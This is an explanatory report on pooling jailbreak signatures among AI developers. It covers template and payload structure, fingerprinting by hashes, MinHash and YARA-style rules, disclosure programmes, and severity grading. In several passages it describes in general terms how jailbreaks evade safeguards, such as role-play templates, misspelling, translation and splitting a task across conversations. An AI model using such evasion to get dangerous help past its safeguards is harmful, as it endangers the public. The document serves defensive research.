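# Shared signature databases for jailbreaks and dangerous outputs across AI developers

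## What a shared signature database is

A shared signature database is a pool of stored patterns that several organisations contribute to and check their own traffic against. Antivirus companies have long shared patterns of known malicious programs this way. The proposal examined here would apply the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If one developer caught somebody tricking its model into giving dangerous help, every other developer could block the same trick without having to discover it independently. Whether this would work depends on details that the phrase "shared database" leaves open, starting with what an entry would be.

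### Jailbreaks, templates and payloads

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon or ransomware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the performance of jailbreak detectors changes over time, represents a malicious prompt x as two pieces of text joined end to end, x = e ∥ p. The payload, p, is the particular harmful request. The exploit, or template, e, is the reusable wording around the request that gets it past the safeguards. Early templates were mostly role-play scenarios that people wrote by hand.

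A template that works with many payloads is a universal jailbreak. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, because a prompt built for one payload takes more effort and is useless to anyone with a different request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of the company's most capable models, also grades jailbreaks by harm. A minor jailbreak unlocks something the developer blocked only out of caution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

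A database entry that stores a whole jailbreak prompt ties the template to one request, but the next user will probably keep the template and change the request.

### The layers around a deployed model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers' usual approach as defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect safeguards so that an attack has to get through all of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic lists much the same safeguards, plus access controls.

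Safety training changes the model itself so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. It is slow to update because retraining a frontier model is expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that a deployed model's training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

Safety classifiers are separate, smaller models that screen prompts, outputs or both to determine which to block. Developers can retrain them far more often than the main model and can choose how strict to make them. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a wide "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers also block many requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through.

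In after-the-fact monitoring, a developer examines records of past conversations. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the developer can use slower tools that need more computation. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. A developer that finds a persistent abuser can close the account.

A signature database could be used in two of these places, as a quick lookup beside the classifiers or as a list of things to search for in old logs.

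### One entry, from discovery to block

Suppose every developer forbids its models to explain how to fold a paper boat. A user of company A's chatbot gets the model to explain the folds by putting the question (the payload) inside a long story about an examination at a harbour school (the template).

*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman of Microsoft, 2025) is the closest published model for what happens next. It describes a system that passes warnings between a single company's services when privacy rules keep them separate. That is easier than sharing among competitors, but the same steps apply.

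Discovery turns raw traffic and outside reports into confirmed jailbreaks. Company A's monitoring might flag the conversation, or a researcher might report it. Anthropic, for example, takes submissions through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Somebody then has to check that the story caused the jailbreak. Piet and colleagues automated this kind of check. Their system separates the template from its payload, attaches it to other known harmful requests, runs each combination through a model and checks whether the answers are harmful. If the harbour story also works for paper hats and paper aeroplanes, company A has found a universal template.

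What goes into submission is that confirmed prompt. What comes out is a record fit to leave the building: the text without personal details, the models it worked on, the date. BinaryShield replaces names, account numbers and the like with placeholders at this point, partly because automated defences sometimes flag innocent people. A record could also carry a severity grade. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and scores four things:

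- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many distinct tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system of this type. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information through the forum, which is an industry body. Anthropic's draft gives the lowest grade, CJS-0, to any jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools, whatever its other scores. The paper boat would get that grade because any children's library has the instructions.

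Fingerprinting turns the text of the record into a signature, a stored pattern used to recognise a known item. The signature can be an exact hash, which is a short code that changes completely if one character of the text changes. It can also be a text rule, such as one that matches any prompt mentioning both a harbour school and an examination, or an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BinaryShield starts from an embedding, reduces each number to a single bit according to its sign, and flips some of the bits at random to make it harder for a recipient to reconstruct the prompt. With the settings used in the paper's main experiments, the harbour story would become a string of 768 ones and zeros.

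Distribution gives every member a copy of that signature. BinaryShield broadcasts it to all the other services. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a variant for open-source security tools, in which the publisher puts a cryptographic seal on the whole feed and each user's software checks the seal before accepting an update. Engineers also call this seal a signature, but it is unrelated to the signatures in the database. Company B now has an entry for the harbour story, though nobody there has read the story.

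When a prompt arrives, B fingerprints it by the same method and counts the bits on which it differs from each fingerprint in B's copy of the pool. Unrelated 768-bit fingerprints differ on about 384 bits, so a count well below that suggests the prompt is related to a known attack. B chooses a cut-off, and the result is yes if the count falls below it and no otherwise. B can run the same comparison on fingerprints of past traffic and may find that the harbour story reached its model three weeks ago.

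In the action stage, B responds to a match according to its own policy. B might block the prompt, pass it to a stricter classifier, or only log it for review. It could also follow Anthropic's practice with Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model. In BinaryShield, each service decides for itself how to respond and reports back only how many matches it found. Members can ignore any entry in the pool.

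### Prompts or outputs

The harbour story is an attack prompt. The members could instead pool known dangerous answers, such as the folding instructions the story was written to extract, and check their models' outputs against them.

Matching on prompts can stop an attack before the model writes anything, and one entry may cover many payloads if the fingerprint mainly captures the template. However, it misses unfamiliar templates. Matching on outputs does not depend on the prompt, so it would still catch a new jailbreak that extracts an old answer. But a language model rarely writes the same answer twice, and a database of full-text dangerous answers would itself be dangerous to hold. A harmful output also does not prove that a jailbreak occurred. Piet and colleagues observe that detectors that read responses often flag prompts that contain no jailbreak but led to a toxic reply.

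### Three designs that share a name

People who talk of a shared database may have any of three designs in mind.

A hash list is designed for automatic matching. Members receive fingerprints and compare traffic against them without needing to see or understand the original content. The list matches only the stored items and anything similar enough under the fingerprinting method. The simplest related system already exists outside the AI companies. A connector documented in Filigran's *PromptIntel* imports adversarial prompts from a collaborative collection and creates a record for each, containing the raw text and a pattern for finding that text again.

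An example library holds the full text of attacks, which members use to retrain their classifiers. Protection then depends on the classifier, which may or may not generalise to prompts outside the library. A case from June 2026 shows this on a small scale. Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and after reviewing their report Anthropic trained a new classifier to block that method of asking, which covers far more than one prompt. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

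In a warning service, people on one security team tell other teams that a certain group is trying a certain class of attack and what to look for, and the recipients work out their own response. This is a form of information sharing. Slides from a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing runs continuously and in several directions, whereas incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after something has gone wrong, and incident response is the work of containing the damage.

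The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the Forum's members, who signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, have exchanged jailbreak repositories and information about threats. This arrangement is closer to a library with a warning service than to a hash list. The designs can also overlap. BinaryShield proposes that recipients use incoming fingerprints both for matching and for training local defences.

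### Counting the mistakes

Three rates recur in the evidence on all these designs. For example, a filter might screen 10,000 prompts, 100 of them jailbreak attempts and 9,900 harmless. It flags 90 of the attempts and 99 of the harmless prompts.

| Rate | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Share of harmful items missed | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items wrongly flagged | 99 of 9,900, or 1% |
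| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer | 4 of 100, or 4% |

In the last row, the model's own training is assumed to stop six of the ten attempts the filter missed. A filter's false negative rate and a system's attack success rate can therefore differ greatly.

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, more than half of the flags in this example (99 out of 189) fall on innocent users, because there are so many more of them. Gill and colleagues describe billions of queries a day across a company's services. At that scale, a false positive rate of just 0.1% would mean stopping a million of every billion harmless prompts.

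There is also a trade-off between the two error rates. A looser cut-off catches more attacks but flags more harmless prompts, so a false negative rate means little without the matching false positive rate. With false positives held at 1%, Piet and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while their own regularly retrained detector missed 0.2%. A detector's average performance can be misleading. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector may rank attacks above harmless prompts most of the time and still score many attacks below the strict threshold that a real service needs.

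Attack success rates depend on how many tries the attacker gets. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Attempts are not quite independent in practice, but if they were, an attacker who made fifty attempts at 1.4% would succeed at least once about half the time.

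### The case for pooling and the case against

The argument for pooling signatures is that attackers already pool jailbreak prompts. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes users who share, reuse and adapt them. On JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, visitors voted templates up or down according to whether they worked. A template that spreads like this will turn up at several companies, each of which has only its own share of the evidence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that no single deployment observes enough attack traffic to characterise new patterns quickly, and that the makers of open-source defences cannot draw on the commercial catalogues. Gill and colleagues add that an attack caught by one service may go unnoticed in another for months, even inside the same company. Antivirus makers faced the same coordination problem decades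 ago and dealt with it by exchanging signatures.

The argument against a shared database is that attackers can reword their prompts. A signature describes an attack that has already happened, and a user can change the wording with almost no effort. Malware authors can do the same once they have built polymorphic malware, which alters its own code with each copy. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers patch what they have found while adversaries look for something new, and they mention one initiative that gathered over 60,000 diverse successful attacks. Some attacks leave barely any text to store, as when a user splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations. Detectors can also become less accurate as jailbreaks change over time, even without deliberate evasion. Piet and colleagues assumed attackers who were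 not trying to evade their detector, trained it on one month of jailbreaks from 2023, and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

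## How jailbreaks get reported and shared today

Six AI developers already exchange jailbreaks under an agreement the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. The Forum has explained the rules in some detail but has said very little about the results.

### What the Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) describes a cautious start. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other firms, and it did the same with OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. Meanwhile the firms' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling what competitors could tell each other and what legal protection they would need. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

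- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended working (jailbreaks belong here)
- threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without authorisation, including who is behind them and what technical traces they leave
- capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously

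The Forum limits all of this to serious risks to public safety and national security. A universal jailbreak would qualify, but one that only gets a model to tell crude jokes presumably would not.

The Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses of shared material. Recipients may use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, strengthen safeguards against known attacks, test their models and look for the same weakness in their own systems. They may also use it to generate synthetic training data that closes a known safety gap, prepare for incidents, do safety research and write internal policy. Every use has to serve safety or security. These terms look broad enough to cover either a hash list or an example library.

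The results are much harder to judge. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged jailbreak repositories and that this had helped it build evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate professional or an attacker might ask. Three months later, the issue brief credited the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of jailbreaks exchanged, the time a jailbreak takes to reach the other five companies, or a comparison of attack success before and after sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no sharing statistics as of September 2026. The public record therefore doesn't show whether members send each other new universal jailbreaks within hours or a file of old ones every few months.

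One outside test suggests that sharing has not brought the members to a common level of protection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, reports what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, the testers could not reliably jailbreak Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could jailbreak Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, for under $300 each. Google had then been party to the agreement for sixteen months. Receiving a repository of jailbreaks evidently does not guarantee strong safeguards, though the exchange may still help, since Gemini might have done even worse without it.

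The Forum wants to admit more companies. In February it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on that. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June, lists the same six members as before. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is among the companies outside the group. According to FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), a jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. Because that jailbreak was already public, DeepSeek did not need a confidential channel to learn about it, and membership would have helped only if the company had then acted.

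Competitors also share an interest in detecting unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's stronger model. The Forum published a brief on distillation in February 2026. In June, Meserole told Congress that clearer guidance on it would be especially valuable to companies unsure what they can share under competition and export control law.

### From an outside researcher to a developer

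The Forum's members can share only the jailbreaks they know about, and outsiders, including some who work for governments, find many of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it in April. The institute tests models in partnership with the developers, so it can report what it finds to them. Independent researchers are in a weaker position, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain, partly from experience, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

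If an independent researcher discovers a jailbreak that unlocks help with chemical weapons, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report it. Both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting the jailbreak. The company then grades it against criteria the researcher cannot see.

The agreement has no end date. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent, even after the company has fixed them. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." If the harbour story jailbreak also works on another company's model, Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether the researcher may warn that company. The first developer could pass the jailbreak on through the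 Forum if both companies are members, but nothing in these programmes makes this automatic. The terms cause the most trouble for jailbreaks that work on many companies' models, which are also the ones most worth sharing.

Secrecy has a purpose, because anybody can use a working jailbreak that is published before the developer can respond. Security researchers used to handle this problem in software with an embargo of a few months, during which they kept quiet in public but could still tell other affected parties in private. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign away the right to speak just to report a company's own mistakes to it. Some jailbreakers don't sign such agreements and instead publish on X, where every developer and every attacker can read the jailbreaks.

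A researcher might try to avoid the problem by writing to all the affected companies before signing anything, but most have no suitable channel for jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have, which cover conventional security flaws such as access to other users' accounts. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, attaching redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

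Google explains its policy by saying that a disclosure programme is not the right tool, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting functions inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Users can report a particular bad answer with either one, but they can't describe a method, and Google does not promise a response.

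Google's reason has some merit, because blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working, whereas a software bug often has a definite fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long a proper fix takes, it could accept reports in the meantime. A developer can add a signature or retrain a classifier while its researchers work on the deeper problem, and it could pass the report to other companies the day it arrives.

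Companies may also have legal reasons to avoid learning about their models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of these risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A shared database would add to this worry, because each entry would be a dated record that every member had received a warning. The Forum also warns in its issue brief that companies will share less if joining a sharing arrangement triggers duties to report to regulators.

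Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks has less restrictive terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and the terms explicitly allow them to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. The more restrictive terms still apply to chemical and biological jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government forced Fable 5 offline.

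### A coordinator for several companies

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse, so that a researcher could submit a jailbreak once and reach every company it affects. The clearinghouse would check who its submitters are and accept reports year-round. It would grade each report on a common scale, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Afterwards the researcher could publish and would receive a bounty paid by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them.

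This would supply much of what the Forum's exchange lacks in public, including a measure of speed. It would also handle discovery and submission, as a signature database would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest it could host shared datasets for training classifiers. They do not propose distributing fingerprints for automatic matching, but a body that already held confirmed prompts could produce them.

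The main drawback is that a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models before anybody had fixed them, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. The proposal also depends on developers agreeing to take part and pay. The recommended first step is for companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements so that researchers can share their findings with governments and other affected developers, publish their grading criteria, keep reporting channels open all year, and disclose how much they use the Forum's exchange.

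Their model is CERT/CC, the computer emergency response coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC has accepted reports of software flaws since 1988. When a flaw affects several vendors, it contacts them, helps arrange fixes, manages the embargo and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out, and no single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely.

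In April 2025, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#667211, warning of two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The note explains the general idea of each attack and lists the affected vendors. A security team can try the idea on its own model, but a matching system needs the text of a prompt or a fingerprint of it.

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, may bring CERT/CC more of this work. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon built it to send reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step towards their clearinghouse and note that it still depends on developers choosing to engage. CERT/CC cannot make a developer such as SpaceXAI respond to a report.

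CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency, jointly receive reports of jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, judge the risk and decide when to allow publication. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Government testers could get more attention than a non-profit. However, foreign developers and some American ones might hesitate to report their unfixed weaknesses to an American intelligence agency.

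### The suspension of Fable 5

CNAS made its proposal two weeks after a dispute over a single jailbreak took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic had released the model in early June 2026. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed its safeguards and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department used export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the model, wherever they were. According to CNAS, no government had used such powers against an AI model in this way before. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone on 12 June. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the model with fewer restrictions.

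The government treated the researchers' finding as a serious jailbreak from what it called a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2026, in *16 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*), instead described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an essay in a security newsletter, adds that Anthropic got the same results from several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5.

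Moussouris reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, unpaid, and doubted that it described a jailbreak. In the account Willison quotes, the researchers gave the model code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it, and the researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris argues that defenders need to repair code and test the repairs, and that a developer cannot remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

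Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned on 1 July, after nineteen days. According to Resilient Cyber, CAISI had independently confirmed that Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique. The fix therefore took less than three weeks, which counts against Google's view that such problems need long-term work. But Moussouris's objection still stands because of the extra false positives on coding requests.

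Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement more than a year earlier, so they had a channel for sharing the finding. But they and the government had no agreed way to decide how much it mattered. A shared database would have made that decision harder. Listing the technique as a severe jailbreak might have led every member to block requests to repair insecure code, while omitting it as ordinary defensive work would have left members unprotected against something the US government considered a threat to national security.

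### Ranking entries by severity

One way to handle such cases is to grade entries by severity, so that members could block the most serious ones automatically and only log the minor ones. Grading would also keep the volume manageable. The Forum's issue brief warns that a vague mandate leads companies to send each other low-value material without context, and Meserole urged Congress to favour useful information over volume.

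Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale around the time of Fable 5's return. It worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using advanced models in cyberdefence. Resilient Cyber lists what scores low and high on each of the scale's four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
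| Breadth | The technique works only on narrow targets | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

A reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A zero for capability gain sets the level at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when no quick fix exists or when the jailbreak combines dangerously with another open one, but they cannot lower it.

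One of Anthropic's published examples concerns Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone jailbroke a model today and got it to find this flaw, the attacker would gain nothing, because every security scanner already detects it. Capability gain would score zero and the grade would be CJS-0. The same jailbreak in December 2021 would have scored high on capability gain because, in the example, no other tool or model could find the flaw then. If the technique found only this one flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. The reviewer could then raise the level, because the draft specifically allows this for a narrow technique that exposes a new and critical flaw in widely deployed software.

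A pool that used this scale would therefore have to regrade its entries as other tools improved. It would probably also need more than one grade per entry, because a template that makes the strongest model produce expert-level attack code might get only textbook material out of a weaker one. The same entry could then be critical for one member and informational for another.

The discoverability axis could delay the sharing of some of the most useful entries if a pool processed them strictly in order of grade. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks and is rated CJS-4, the top of the scale. A signature should catch this kind of jailbreak most easily, because many people will paste the same text. An equally powerful prompt known to only one trusted researcher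 would score zero for discoverability and might be graded lower. The lower grade is sensible as a measure of present danger, but members would benefit most from receiving the prompt before it leaked.

CNAS offers another set of four axes. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, correspond roughly to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, for a longer conversation or throughout a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth would be useful to record in a database because a filter that examines one prompt at a time may miss an attack spread across many prompts.

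The draft's closest equivalent in software security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns against copying the way organisations used it. For years many, including the US federal government, decided what to fix first mainly by CVSS score, although the score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or attackers can reach the affected system. The essay cites research that found prioritising by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal deadlines on the score and now uses a method that considers more context.

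Jailbreak grades could fail in the same way. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. Members of a signature pool could count how often each entry matched real traffic, and even a rough count would supply the evidence of exploitation that CVSS lacked.

The essay also objects to companies grading flaws in their own products, and would prefer that a broader body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author is a founding member of a competing OWASP project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, but the objection is reasonable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also raise it, pointing out that developers like to boast of surviving outside tests and so have a motive to grade successful attacks leniently. Developers already use the scale's terms to describe their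 own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, states that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the model.

The Forum's own proposal followed in November. Ferreira reported that it is modelled on CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. The scale would give the Forum's six members common terms for the jailbreaks they exchange. The industry would still do the grading, unless the Forum let someone outside its membership check the scores.

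## How text is turned into a signature

Members can match a jailbreak automatically only after someone has turned its text into a signature. The five main ways to do this differ mostly in how much a text can be reworded and still match.

Take one sentence from the harbour story: "At the harbour school examination, the old captain asks every pupil to fold a paper boat." Company A stores a signature of it, and company B later receives four versions:

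- a copy with different capitals and spacing
- the same sentence with "sailor" in place of "captain"
- a paraphrase, "Children taking the test at a seaside academy must each make a boat out of paper for a retired skipper"
- a French translation

Attackers make changes like these on purpose. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families. One family disguises the text, for example by misspelling words, splitting them with punctuation, swapping in synonyms, rephrasing whole sentences or translating the request into a less common language.

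The table gives the results company B could expect. They are predictions from how each method works, not measurements.

| Version | Exact hash | Fuzzy hash | Written rule | Embedding | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Match | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| One word changed | No match | Probable match | Match | Match | Match |
| Paraphrase | No match | No match | No match | Probable match | Probable match |
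| Translation | No match | No match | No match | Depends on the embedding model | Probable match |

### Exact hashes

Before hashing the sentence, company A's software normalises it by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and reducing each run of spaces to one. A hash function such as SHA-256 then turns the result into a 256-bit code, whatever the length of the text. Company B does the same to each incoming prompt and looks the code up in a table. The lookup takes about as long with a million entries as with a thousand. Two different texts are so unlikely to share a code that company B can ignore the possibility.

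Changing "captain" to "sailor" or using a new payload flips about half the bits, so the new code looks unrelated to the old one. Company A could instead hash each sentence of the template separately, and company B would then get a match if the user leaves even one sentence unchanged. But ordinary sentences in the template would also match harmless prompts.

Better normalisation can undo some disguises, for example by replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets with standard ones or removing full stops from the middle of words. But every member has to normalise text in exactly the same way, because one leftover space produces a different hash.

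### Fuzzy hashes

A fuzzy hash gives similar texts similar codes, much as a perceptual hash does for images. One common method cuts the text into overlapping sequences of words. With sequences of three, the harbour sentence begins "at the harbour", "the harbour school", "harbour school examination", and its 16 words yield 14 sequences. If A and B now stand for the sets of sequences in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

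J = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

which is the number of sequences the texts share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Replacing "captain" with "sailor" removes three sequences and adds three new ones. The two versions share 11 of 17, so J is about 0.65. The paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the original, and neither does the translation, so for both of them J is zero.

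Storing all the sequences would take up space and reveal the text. MinHash replaces them with a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to each sequence, and the software keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions and stores the 100 minimums, which take about 400 bytes. For each hash function, every sequence in A∪B is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts have the same minimum exactly when the sequence with that number belongs to both. The chance that the minimums agree is therefore |A∩B| / |A∪B|, which is J. The share of the 100 minimums that agree estimates J, usually to within about 0.05.

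Comparing each prompt with every entry in a large pool would still be slow. To avoid this, the software divides the list into b bands of r numbers each ("rows") and treats two texts as a candidate match only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For texts of similarity s, a given band agrees completely with probability s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance of a candidate match is

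1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 rows, this chance is about 0.05 at s = 0.3, 0.47 at s = 0.5 and 0.9996 at s = 0.8. It is about 0.91 for the sentence with "sailor". Company B looks up each band for an exact match, then makes a full comparison only with the few entries that match in at least one band. Adding bands catches more distant variants, while adding rows to each band excludes more accidental matches.

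The formula also shows that fuzzy hashes work much better on the long role-play templates that people paste from forums than on short templates. Suppose a jailbreak has a 280-word template followed by a 20-word payload, and another user replaces the whole payload. The two prompts still have a similarity of about 0.87 and will almost certainly become a candidate match. If the template and payload are 50 words each, replacing the payload cuts the similarity to about 0.32 and the chance of a candidate match to about 7%.

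Gill and colleagues measured how much rewording degrades SimHash, a related fuzzy hash that condenses a text into a single string of bits. They used GPT-4o to replace words in real attack prompts with synonyms, and then to paraphrase the prompts completely. They scored SimHash with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of matches that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks caught). SimHash still scored 0.96 with twenty words replaced. Its score fell to 0.77 on full paraphrases, where a quarter of its matches were wrong and it missed a fifth of the attacks.

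### Written rules

A person can also write down what to look for. The simplest tool is a regular expression, a pattern that allows for variation in the text. `harbou?r\s+school` matches "harbour school" in British or American spelling with any amount of space between the words. YARA, a tool that malware analysts have used since 2013, combines such patterns with "and", "or" and "not". A YARA-style rule for the harbour story might require both that pattern and a word beginning with "exam".

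The pool stores the text of the rule, and company B's software searches each prompt for the patterns, which takes almost no computing time. Nova-Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill*, a tool that uses such rules to monitor AI agents, lists keyword matching as taking about a millisecond. Writing the rule takes longer, because an analyst has to choose words that every copy of the jailbreak will contain and few harmless prompts will. If the analyst chooses well, the rule still matches when the user changes the payload, the captain and most of the plot. It misses the paraphrase because the paraphrase moves the examination to a seaside academy.

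Cisco applies YARA rules to prompts in a commercial product. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes how the company turns reports of new attacks into rules. Software identifies patterns that might suit a rule, and an analyst writes the rule. The team then runs the updated rules on all its stored prompts and inspects every change in which prompts the rules flag. After a second check in a test environment, Cisco releases the update to customers gradually and keeps older versions in case it has to revert.

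Cisco uses rules mainly for attacks with a fixed template, and as a stopgap while it retrains its classifiers, which generalise better. A new classifier needs days to weeks of staged checks because retraining can change how it handles prompts unrelated to the new attack. The effect of adding one rule is much easier to predict.

### Nearest match among embeddings

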